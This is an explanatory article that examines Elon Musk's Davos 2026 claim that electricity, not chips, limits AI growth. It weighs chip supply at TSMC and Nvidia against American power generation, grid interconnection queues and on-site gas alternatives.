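# Elon Musk's Davos 2026 claim that electricity, not chips, will limit AI growth

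## What Musk said at Davos and how to check it

On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, that a shortage of electricity, not of computer chips, limits how fast artificial intelligence can spread. Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. The chips need a large and steady supply of power, so a company that buys more of them must also find more electricity. Musk claims that electricity has become harder to get than the chips. He has a financial interest in the answer because he runs companies that sell solar equipment, rocket launches and computing.

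Musk made the claim in a half-hour interview with Larry Fink, who heads the investment firm BlackRock and was then interim co-chair of the World Economic Forum. Musk was a last-minute guest and had called the meeting elitist for years, according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2026). Fink asked him what bottlenecks stood in the way of the future he described and whether its benefits would be broad. In the Forum's transcript, Musk answers only the second question, saying that AI keeps getting cheaper and that its makers want as many customers as possible. When Fink pressed him on "the compute, the chips, the fab, the powering" (a fab is a chip factory), Musk replied that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power."

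Musk argued that AI chip output is rising exponentially while electricity supply grows by a few percent a year, so factories will eventually produce chips that nobody can power. He expected this to happen "very soon, maybe even later this year", except in China, where he said electricity was growing tremendously, led by solar power.

A fair test has to account for Musk's "maybe". *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's own live blog (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), left the word out and reported that he expected the surplus of chips later in the year. Musk was firm about the trend but tentative about the date.

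### The growth figure

The Forum's transcript gives the growth in electricity supply as "10 percent, 4 percent a year, max", which makes no sense as a maximum. It has other signs of machine transcription, such as "Neelan" for "Elon", and the World Economic Forum (2026) warns on another Davos podcast transcript that speech recognition software produced the text and may have made errors. Rev's transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF*, gives the line as "3%, 4% a year max" and attributes it to Fink, who is finishing Musk's sentence, and Musk answers "Yeah."

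News reports mostly give similar figures. pv magazine USA (2026) gives 4 percent, and Business Today's *Elon Musk Warns At Davos* (2026) gives 3 to 4 percent, which it applies to American demand. Another Business Today article (2026) gives 4 to 5 percent. The best reading is 3 to 4 percent, though Musk may only have agreed to that figure.

The two transcripts also differ on who said that China is building 100 gigawatts of nuclear power. The Forum's attributes the statement to Musk, while Rev's attributes it to Fink. Rev's is probably right, since Fink says the same thing in another interview, excerpted in Grabien's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink*.

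### The claims with dates

Musk attached deadlines, some firmer than others, to several more predictions in the same half hour. The wording here follows the Forum's transcript.

| Prediction | Musk's deadline | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Outside China, more AI chips than anyone can turn on | "very soon, maybe even later this year" | Possibly by the end of 2026 |
| SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes fully reusable, cutting the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100 | "hopefully this year" | End of 2026 |
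| Tesla and SpaceX can make 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year in the United States | "about three years or something" | Around January 2029 |
| SpaceX launches solar-powered AI satellites | "within a few years" | No firm date |
| Space is the cheapest place to run AI | "within two years, maybe three, three at the latest" | January 2028 to January 2029 |

Musk revised the last deadline two weeks after Davos. Fortune (2026) reported that he said on a podcast that space would be the best place for AI "in 36 months, but probably closer to 30 months". That moves the early end of the range from January to August 2028 and barely changes the late end.

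The size of the solar target is unclear. Musk said the two companies' teams were "both separately" working toward 100 gigawatts a year, and pv magazine USA could not tell whether he meant 100 each or 100 combined. The target does clearly refer to manufacturing, so panels count toward it even if they have not yet been connected. Rev's transcript includes the words "of manufactured solar power", and *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, Akram's summary for the Forum, describes the target as manufacturing capacity.

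### What a limiting factor is

A limiting factor is the input whose shortage sets the pace of growth, so more of any other input would not help. It need not be the most expensive one. In *Elon Musk*, the podcast interview of 5 February 2026 in which Musk gave the 30-to-36-month forecast, Patel said that energy makes up only 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data center. Musk answered that the issue was the availability of energy. These points can both be true, because a company may be willing to pay double for electricity and still find that nobody can supply it this year.

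A limiting factor can itself be limited by something else. If the grid cannot supply a data center, its owner can generate power on the site with gas turbines, but Musk told Patel that the makers had sold out of turbines through 2030 because of a shortage of the blades and vanes inside them. Only three companies cast these parts, and a buyer can get everything else in the turbine 12 to 18 months sooner. On that account, a developer who has land, money, gas and chips would still have to wait for the castings. Electricity, turbines or castings could each be called the limiting factor, depending on how far back one traces the shortage, and much of the disagreement about Musk's claim is of this kind.

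When one shortage eases, another becomes the limit. Six days after Davos, on a Tesla earnings call, Musk called chips "the probable constraint in three or four years" and said that Tesla would have to build its own chip factory, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). So even by his own account, electricity will be a tighter limit than chips for only a few years.

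### Gigawatts, and what they leave out

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces energy. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws one gigawatt for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Musk put average American electricity use at 500 GW, which comes to about 4,380 terawatt-hours a year.

Chip counts can also be converted to gigawatts. Musk told Patel that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly one gigawatt of generation, or about three kilowatts each. That figure includes the networking and storage around the chips, cooling for the hottest hour of the year, and a reserve for when generators are down for service. Counting only the chips' own consumption would give a much smaller number, so it helps to know which of these any figure for "gigawatts of AI" includes.

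A power plant's rated capacity is the most it can produce. Its average output is lower, especially for solar panels, because of night, cloud and winter. Average output divided by rated capacity is the capacity factor, which Musk used on stage without naming it. He said China was installing over 1,000 GW of solar a year, divided by "four or five", and got around 250 GW of steady power, or half of average American use. Those divisors correspond to capacity factors of 25 and 20 percent, and dividing by five would give 200 GW. The method is sound, although pv magazine USA noted that he had overstated how much solar China installs. By the same conversion, a year's output from factories making 100 GW of panels annually would supply 20 to 25 GW of continuous power, given enough batteries to cover the night.

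The same arithmetic can be used to check another of Musk's claims, that a square of solar panels 100 miles on a side could power the entire United States. Supplying an average of 500 GW at a capacity factor of 25 percent takes 2,000 GW of panels, which he would fit into 10,000 square miles. In the February interview, Patel allowed more space, putting 4,000 GW of panels on 1 percent of American land, or about 35,000 square miles. At that density, the square would have to be some 130 miles on a side. Musk's estimate leaves little room between panels, but his point holds because either square would cover well under 1 percent of the country.

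The units also reveal a weakness in the main argument. Electricity growth of 3 or 4 percent a year is exponential too, though at a lower rate than chip growth and from a far larger base. Four percent of 500 GW is 20 GW of additional average power in a single year, enough to run more than six million GB300s by Musk's own ratio. Chip output is growing by 40 to 50 percent a year, according to the summary of his September address to G20 ministers in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026). At those rates, the chips' demand for power must eventually outgrow the supply. Working out when requires figures in gigawatts for both, rather than percentages alone, and some idea of how much of the new supply will go to homes, factories and cars instead.

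### Four questions inside one claim

Musk's phrase "more chips than we can turn on" combines several questions that have different answers, and evidence on one does little to settle the others.

Musk's "we" seemed to mean the world except China, but Fortune reported the remark as a warning about the United States. The difference is large, judging by an estimate Musk cited later in the year. On 29 August he posted that about 15 GW of the AI computing capacity produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year, a figure he called the consensus. *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gave the underlying numbers. Factories would make 45 to 50 GW of AI chips in 2027, and the world would have room and power for about 33 GW. North America would receive 33 to 35 GW of the chips and be able to run about 20 GW. That leaves the rest of the world with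 12 to 15 GW of chips and about 13 GW of capacity, so nearly all of the shortfall is in North America. Such a shortage might send data centers abroad before it did much to slow AI as a whole.

The constraint may also be delivering power rather than generating it. The same article says that America does not lack generation, and the obstacles it lists include queues for grid connections, shortages of transformers and switchgear, permits, and waiting times for gas turbines. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, likewise argues that the country has the electricity but struggles to get it where data centers need it. Some of Musk's own numbers support this view. He told Patel that American plants produce over 1,000 GW at peak against average use of 500 GW, so much of their capacity sits idle at night. He concluded that Tesla's cars and robots escape the constraint because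 they carry their own chips and can charge overnight, and he limited his prediction to "large clusters" of chips in one place. Large clusters also run through the afternoon peak, so idle capacity at night would meet only part of their demand. Still, if delivery is the problem, more transformers and faster permits might help in a way that a new solar factory would not.

A finished chip also needs a building, cooling and a network before it can use any power. Musk acknowledged this in the August post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reproduces. He said the problem is "harder than just finding power", because someone also has to build the transformers, wiring, chillers and networking. Even a steady installation delay leaves a gap when output is growing. If chip output grows 45 percent a year and every chip takes three months to get from the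 factory to a working data center, the chips switched on in a given year are those that left the factory in the twelve months starting three months earlier, when output was smaller. They fall about 9 percent short of the year's production, or 17 percent with a six-month delay. On output of 45 to 50 GW, that is roughly 4 GW or 8 GW of chips "not turned on", even with no shortage of electricity. Idle chips would therefore not by themselves prove Musk right, because they could be idle for reasons other than a lack of power.

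The last ambiguity is when the shortage will begin. In 2024 Musk told a conference held by the German engineering company Bosch that AI developers would fail to find enough electricity to run all their chips the following year, according to New Atlas, in *Elon Musk*. At Davos he gave the date as perhaps late 2026, and in the August post as 2027. The changing dates are some reason for doubt, though a real shortage that worsened gradually could produce the same series of forecasts. In September he told the G20 that the power crisis had already begun.

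Musk's argument for the longer run is different. He told Fink that the sun holds 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass and accounts for practically all of its energy, so an industry that keeps growing must eventually collect energy in space. He was thinking of hundreds of terawatts a year, and the United States uses half a terawatt. This argument could be correct even if every chip made in 2026 had power, and idle chips in Texas this winter would not be evidence for it.

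## How many gigawatts of AI chips are made

Musk's argument starts from the correct premise that AI chip output is growing exponentially. Manufacturers made very roughly 30 GW of AI chips in 2026, about as much as they had sold in all the years before. This is an estimate because manufacturers do not report their output in gigawatts, and Nvidia, the largest seller, does not publish how many chips it ships. Chips were scarce in 2026 as well, because factories could not keep up with orders.

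### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. A factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer over several months, then cuts it into dies, the pieces that do the computing. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the leading AI chips from designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. In 2026 many of these designers were moving to the same family of 3-nanometer manufacturing processes, which TSMC calls N3, and TSMC could not make enough N3 wafers for them all.

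The dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which is very fast memory made of chips stacked on top of one another. An AI chip cannot work without it, and HBM was also in short supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio will approach four with the generation introduced in 2026. Each AI chip also carries more HBM than before. Memory makers would normally have shifted production toward HBM, but ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable, and sometimes more so.

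In the next step, packaging, a factory mounts the dies and the memory on a shared base that connects them. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, had limited the supply of AI chips in earlier years. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. Outside firms such as Amkor can do some of the work, and TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not produce. TSMC still wanted more packaging capacity, however. In July, it raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, an increase S&P Global (2026) attributed to 2-nanometer manufacturing and advanced packaging.

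Finally, server makers put the packaged chips into racks. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 AI chips along with ordinary processors and network switches. Racks were less of a supply problem than silicon in 2026, though some parts ran low. On TSMC's October earnings call, which 华尔街见闻 transcribed, an analyst said lasers for network equipment were in tight supply.

### Converting chips to gigawatts

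Nvidia rates the Blackwell chip in its GB200 servers at about 1,200 watts, the most it should draw under sustained load. One million of these chips would draw 1.2 GW by themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site, such as networking and cooling. On that basis, a million chips need a site with 3 GW of power.

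Other figures support the multiplier. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* separately finds that AI chips account for about 40 percent of the power used in an AI data center, which also implies a multiplier of 2.5. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the American electric power industry's research institute, describes a 1.2 GW site that OpenAI planned in Abilene, Texas, for 400,000 Blackwell chips. That is three kilowatts per chip, the same as Musk's ratio for the newer GB300.

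The overhead varies. EPRI puts the Memphis data center of xAI, Musk's AI company, at about 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the overhead there was only about 2.1. The chip in the GB300 is rated at about 1,400 watts. At an overhead of 2.5, a million of them would need 3.5 GW, compared with 3 GW by Musk's ratio. Differences in overhead alone could easily throw off any conversion from chips to gigawatts by 15 or 20 percent.

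To apply its method to the whole industry, Epoch AI counted the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since the start of 2022, multiplied each type by its rated power, and applied the overhead. The total at the end of 2025 was about 30 GW, close to the peak electricity demand of New York State. The chips themselves account for about 12 GW of that.

This is the power the chips would need if they all ran at full load at once. Actual consumption was lower. Epoch's method counts a chip as soon as a manufacturer has sold it, whether or not anyone has plugged it in. Epoch also had to extrapolate some of the sales for the last quarter of 2025.

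Other estimates are lower. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, forecast that AI data centers would reach about 21 GW in 2025. EPRI's paper, for which Epoch prepared the charts, put American AI capacity at only 5 GW in August 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later, because the United States has far more than a sixth of the world's AI chips. The chips are also hard to locate. Epoch AI estimates that its database of individual data centers covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 percent.

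### Output in 2026

The estimates agree better on growth than on the total. The ITU report gives 0.4 GW for 2020, 4.3 GW for 2023 and 21 GW for 2025. Capacity therefore grew exponentially, multiplying by about 2.2 each year in both periods. The largest single data center has grown at a similar pace. By Epoch's count, the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Those figures cover all existing chips, but Musk was talking about new ones. If Epoch's total also grew by a factor of 2.2 in 2025 to reach 30 GW, it was a little under 14 GW a year earlier, and manufacturers sold about 16 GW of chips during 2025.

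Growth in AI chip production in 2026 has to be estimated from revenue, which is an imperfect guide. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That probably overstates the growth in gigawatts, because newer chips tend to cost more per watt and the figure includes network equipment. A lower bound comes from TSMC's January forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by an average of 55 to 60 percent a year between 2024 and 2029. Growth of 55 to 110 percent from 16 GW in 2025 gives 25 to 34 GW for 2026.

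The numbers behind Musk's August post allow a rough check. If they include the same overheads, 45 to 50 GW in 2027 and his growth rate of 40 to 50 percent a year imply 30 to 36 GW in 2026. The two ranges overlap at 30 to 34 GW. Thirty gigawatts, equivalent to ten million Blackwells, is a reasonable central figure, but the true number could be several gigawatts higher or lower.

Counting chips directly would be better, but the public counts are sparse and confusing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in autumn 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's term for its AI chips) over four quarters, according to RYT9's *Nvidia คาดยอดขายชิปพุ่งเท่าตัวปีหน้า รับการลงทุน AI ทั่วโลก* (2026), a Thai news report. At three kilowatts each, they would need 18 GW, more than the whole industry's estimated sales for 2025. Huang probably counted each of the two large dies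 in a Blackwell package as a GPU, which would mean three million packages, or about 9 GW.

### The N3 shortage

Chiam and colleagues consider wafers made on TSMC's N3 process one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, possibly the biggest. TSMC began selling N3 chips in 2023, mainly for phones and personal computers. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 then moved to N3 at about the same time, as did many of the ordinary processors and network chips that go into the same racks. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, still use older processes. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026.

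A research firm projected in March that AI would use just under 60 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC does not publish this share. The firm also expected N3 lines to run at more than 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which TSMC can manage by moving some production steps to other factories.

Part of the rapid growth in AI chip output comes from taking wafers from other products. Even if TSMC made no more N3 wafers in 2027 than in 2026, raising AI's share from 60 to 86 percent would increase the supply for AI by 43 percent. Phone and computer makers would give up those wafers, some because they are moving to the newer 2-nanometer process anyway. This shift can't be repeated, because taking every remaining N3 wafer after that would add only 16 percent. Most of the growth after 2027 therefore has to come from new factories or newer processes.

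A slump in phone sales would not help much either. Chiam and colleagues calculate that shifting a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips. If each drew three kilowatts, as Blackwell does, they would total about 2 GW. Rubin draws more power, so the total would be somewhat higher, but the shift would still add less than a tenth to the year's output.

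Those chips would also need memory. In one scenario from Chiam and colleagues, a 25 percent fall in consumer device sales frees memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured in bits. But HBM needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer sales to fall by 10 to 15 percent, which would free much less.

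### Why new factories take years

TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom. *TSMC Risk*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, points out that the company's investment was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Investment then rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025 and at least $60 billion in 2026.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that a factory takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. The company has to put up the building and its cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air, before technicians can install and adjust the equipment, which takes months. Chiam and colleagues name cleanroom space as the reason TSMC could not simply add N3 lines.

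Some chipmaking machines are hard to get. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers of a chip. ASML depends on specialized suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, so it cannot quickly increase production when orders jump. TSMC said in October that equipment supply was tight and that it was working with suppliers well in advance.

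In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to N3, its 3-nanometer process, and adding new N3 factories, which it does not normally do once a process has reached its planned capacity. One factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and a second there a year later. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, and its second factory in Japan in 2028.

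Chip designers could turn to Samsung or Intel instead, but switching is also slow. Wei, who has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, said a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new process and another one to two years to reach full production. On that timetable, a designer who switched in 2026 would get few chips from the new supplier before 2029.

### Wei's statement that chips were the bottleneck

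A week before Musk spoke in Davos, Wei reported nearly the opposite view. A Citigroup analyst asked him how TSMC took account of the limited electricity available to data centers. According to the transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he had asked the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips the same question. They told him that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should solve that first. Wei added that TSMC had itself checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far.

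Wei had an interest in saying this. Investors were worried that TSMC was about to spend more than $50 billion on a bubble, and he admitted on the same call that he was "very nervous" too. He needed to reassure shareholders that data centers would have enough power, because without it they would stop ordering chips and TSMC's new factories would stand idle. Scarcity also gives a supplier more bargaining power with its customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who saw TSMC's October call as a sign that the company was asserting this power more openly.

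The cloud companies wanted TSMC to build more factories, so they were unlikely to tell Wei that they might not have enough electricity to run the chips.

But the statement was also awkward for TSMC, since it amounted to admitting that the company had built too little. Stratechery uses it to argue that TSMC's customers should help Samsung or Intel become serious competitors, which Wei would not want. TSMC also stands to lose a great deal if Wei is wrong about power. By October it had sent its own teams to check construction progress and electricity supply at American data centers, and Wei said the feedback was good. These checks are better evidence than customers' assurances, although TSMC has not published what the teams found.

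His account and the SemiAnalysis figures are strong evidence that chips were scarce, but much weaker evidence that electricity was plentiful. A company can be short of both, and a cloud provider with power for its next data center may have none for the one after that.

### The outlook for 2027

On 17 September 2026, Huang told reporters at a summit in Scotland that he expected to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. Nvidia's formal guidance, issued in August, was lower, at 70 percent revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*). Colette Kress, then finance chief, said that revenue could double if Nvidia were not short of supply. Huang's forecast is therefore best read as what Nvidia could sell if its suppliers kept up. He has since stepped down, and Kress is interim chief executive.

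Nvidia has backed its expectations with orders. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its November results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The August forecast implies revenue of about $673 billion in the next fiscal year. At the 71 to 72 percent gross margin Nvidia expects for the current quarter, production costs would be about $190 billion. The commitments are about twice that, though some may run for several years.

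TSMC's October call suggests that supply will remain the limit. The company raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44 percent, from close to 30 percent in January. It also expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the call. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports a less definite view from Wei, who said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded.

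If output in gigawatts grew 70 percent, as Nvidia forecast for its revenue, the industry would go from making about 30 GW of new chips in 2026 to about 50 GW in 2027. Huang's doubling would bring the 2027 figure to 60 GW. The estimate Musk cited in August, 45 to 50 GW, is therefore fairly cautious, though it still assumes that TSMC's new N3 lines and the memory makers deliver on time.

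## Connecting American data centers to electricity

The US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects American electricity generation to grow by about 2.6 percent in 2026, after growth of 2.7 percent in 2025. Both rates are a little below the 3 to 4 percent that Musk accepted at Davos. The November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts generation at 4,425 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 4,539 in 2026, an increase equivalent to 13 GW running all year. Half of the roughly 30 GW of AI chips made worldwide in 2026 would need more than that at full load. Data centers also have to share the new supply. The EIA expects the commercial sector, which covers shops and offices as well as data centers, to account for 63 percent of the growth in electricity sales in 2026, as Utility Dive reported.

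Musk was therefore right that generation is growing slowly, but that doesn't prove it cannot grow faster. Grids store very little electricity, so power plants generate almost exactly what customers use at any moment, and generation grows only as fast as use does. American use barely changed between 2005 and 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), so the industry had little reason to build more than it did. From the 1950s to the 1970s, when households were buying air conditioners and washing machines, use grew by 5 percent or more a year. The EIA expects growth of only 1.2 percent in 2027, partly because it forecasts a milder summer, which doesn't affect how fast companies can build power plants. Generation figures also leave out unmet demand, because a data center that can't get electricity opens later or somewhere else.

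New power plants give a better idea of what the industry can do. Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Such plans tend to slip. Halfway through 2025, developers expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar*, but they added 11 GW less. Solar seems to have slipped again in 2026. Developers initially planned 43.4 GW of large solar plants for the year, but the EIA's November forecast has solar capacity rising by only 31 GW. Batteries are closer to schedule. The EIA reported in August that operators had added 8.3 GW in the first half of the year and planned 14 GW for the second, a total of about 22 GW, compared with the 24 GW originally planned.

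Rated capacity also overstates how much these plants help when electricity is scarcest, often on a winter morning or a summer evening. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, written in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adjusts for this using ratings from PJM. PJM runs the largest American grid, covering an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, and estimates what share of each kind of plant's capacity it can count on when demand peaks. The table applies those ratings to the plants that developers planned for 2026.

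| Type of plant | Planned for 2026 | Share PJM counts on at peak | Useful at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 13% | 5.6 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 34% | 4.0 GW |
| Natural gas | 6.3 GW | 78% | 4.9 GW |

At peak demand, the more than 61 GW of planned plants would count for less than 15 GW. Most of the remaining planned capacity is batteries, which can supply power for a few hours but must first be charged from other sources. This estimate is rough because ratings differ between regions, and solar probably counts for more in Texas, where demand peaks in August. Owners also plan to retire 13 GW of coal plants by the end of 2027, which would remove about 11 GW at peak under PJM's 84 percent rating for coal. CSIS finds that the American fleet's capacity at peak has not grown since 2010, even though its nameplate capacity rose by 172 GW.

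### Why location matters

A data center needs power at one particular place, so even a large national surplus might not help it. Texas runs its own grid with few links to its neighbors, so a spare gas plant there can't supply a data center in Virginia. Power lines also limit how much electricity can move within a single grid. When a line is full, the operator has to run an expensive plant near the customers while a cheaper one farther away sits idle. Works in Progress puts the extra cost of such inefficiencies at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45 percent in a year.

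Northern Virginia has the most data centers and the worst delays, with waits of up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS. Developers keep building there because the region has excellent fiber-optic connections and is close to many users. CSIS expects it to host at least 20 GW of data centers by 2030. Companies that train AI models care less about distance from users, so they can look for power elsewhere. CSIS listed no existing data center capacity in Louisiana or Mississippi, but the two states had already attracted projects of several gigawatts.

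PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, is short of generation as well as power lines. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, made by Works in Progress and Gillett, that America has enough electricity and the problem is getting it to data centers. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. In 2025 the cost jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and PJM still could not buy as much capacity as it expected to need. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell short by 6.8 GW, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026).

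The two shortages share a cause, though. New power plants also need grid connections, and many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited at least five years in PJM's queue. Works in Progress cites an estimate that connecting 30 percent of them would have cut the cost of the 2025 auction by 63 percent.

### How a grid connection works

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for power, stating where it wants it, how much and when. A large new load can change power flows across a whole region. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, for example, will draw 1.2 GW at peak, as much power as 313,000 typical American family homes, all at one point on the network.

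Requests have been cheap to make, so developers make too many. Some apply before they have a customer, and some apply in several places for one project to see which offers the best terms. On the main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, data centers had asked for 143.5 GW by October 2025. By August 2026, ERCOT faced an estimated 474 GW of requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Total demand on the grid had never exceeded 85.9 GW. Most of the proposed data centers will never be built, but ERCOT can't easily tell which ones.

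Next, engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out what to replace and what it would cost. The developer uses this estimate to decide whether to continue. If the developer continues, the engineers design the physical connection and give a second estimate. The developer then signs an agreement or withdraws.

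When one project withdraws, others can be sent back to an earlier stage. Suppose a developer was going to pay for a new line, and a later applicant's study assumed that the line would exist. If the developer withdraws, engineers may have to repeat the later study without the line, and somebody else may have to pay for the missing upgrade. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the bill for a wind farm that was already running from $33.5 million to $99 million. Many operators now study projects in groups, so one withdrawal affects fewer results.

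Works in Progress gives typical waits for power plants, which go through much the same steps as data centers. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. The median wait for the whole connection was 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. The two medians probably cover different sets of projects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the studies and negotiations took longer than the construction.

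Construction also causes delays, because the utility may need new lines, substations, circuit breakers and transformers. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and a large data center needs several to step power down from the high voltage of long-distance lines. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, cites a presidential advisory council's 2024 finding that buyers were waiting two to five years for transformers, up from less than one year in 2020. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait at four to five years. In late 2023, the wait for high-voltage circuit breakers, which cut the current when something goes wrong, was almost three years. A developer that already has its building and chips may still be waiting for one of these parts.

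Finally, the utility tests the equipment and switches on the power. It can supply power in stages, so a data center may open with a fraction of what it asked for and get the rest as the utility completes upgrades. The full wait for data centers varies widely. CSIS's figure of seven years is the upper end for Northern Virginia, and Norris and colleagues cite reports of seven to ten years at some utilities. Neither figure is an average, and a site near a strong substation with spare capacity could get power much sooner.

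### Ways around the queue

A developer that can't wait may generate its own electricity, most often by burning natural gas on the site. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering off-grid power. According to CSIS, gas appeals to them because a gas plant can run at any hour, sit beside the data center, and take as little as a year to build. In Memphis, xAI used rented gas generators, which cost more to run than a large power plant.

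Gas turbines are hard to get. CSIS found in early 2025 that the three big makers, GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens, had orders stretching past 2028, and that a project ordering then was unlikely to run before 2030. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* describes delivery times approaching seven years, which would make the wait for a large turbine about as long as the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia. American developers have built gas plants much faster in the past, adding over 220 GW between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year, compared with the 6.3 GW they planned to add to the grid in 2026. Construction is now limited by how many turbines factories can produce and by the supply of the blade and vane castings that Musk described to Patel. Makers can increase production if they are confident that the orders will last.

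Smaller turbines and piston engines can arrive sooner, but they tend to burn more fuel for each unit of electricity. Any gas-powered site needs a pipeline and an air pollution permit. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators so that it can keep running when a generator breaks down.

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it or using a turbine. They come in small modules that a supplier can install quickly, but they still need a gas pipeline. They usually cost more than a large gas plant of the same capacity, and their working parts wear out after some years. The industry that makes them is also small compared with the turbine industry.

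Batteries are easier to get. American grids had nearly 52 GW of them by mid-2026, and operators plan to add 26 GW in 2027. But a battery only stores electricity for later. To run a 1 GW data center for four hours, it must hold 4 gigawatt-hours and then recharge. Batteries therefore can't replace a grid connection, but they can help a utility that has enough power for a site except on a few hot afternoons a year.

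### Cutting use at peak hours

Utilities build their systems for the highest demand they expect, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. Norris and colleagues studied 22 regional grids that together carry 95 percent of the country's peak demand. Average demand on a typical grid was only 53 percent of its peak. The researchers asked how much new demand these grids could serve without new power plants if the new customers agreed to use less when the system was close to its limit.

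The researchers took hourly demand on each grid from 2016 to 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter peaks as the most the grid could supply in those seasons. They then added the same amount of new demand to every hour and counted anything above the peak as electricity the new customers would have to give up. On a grid with a peak of 100 GW, for example, 10 GW of new data centers could run at full power whenever other customers used 90 GW or less. If the others used 96 GW, the data centers would have to cut their use by 6 GW.

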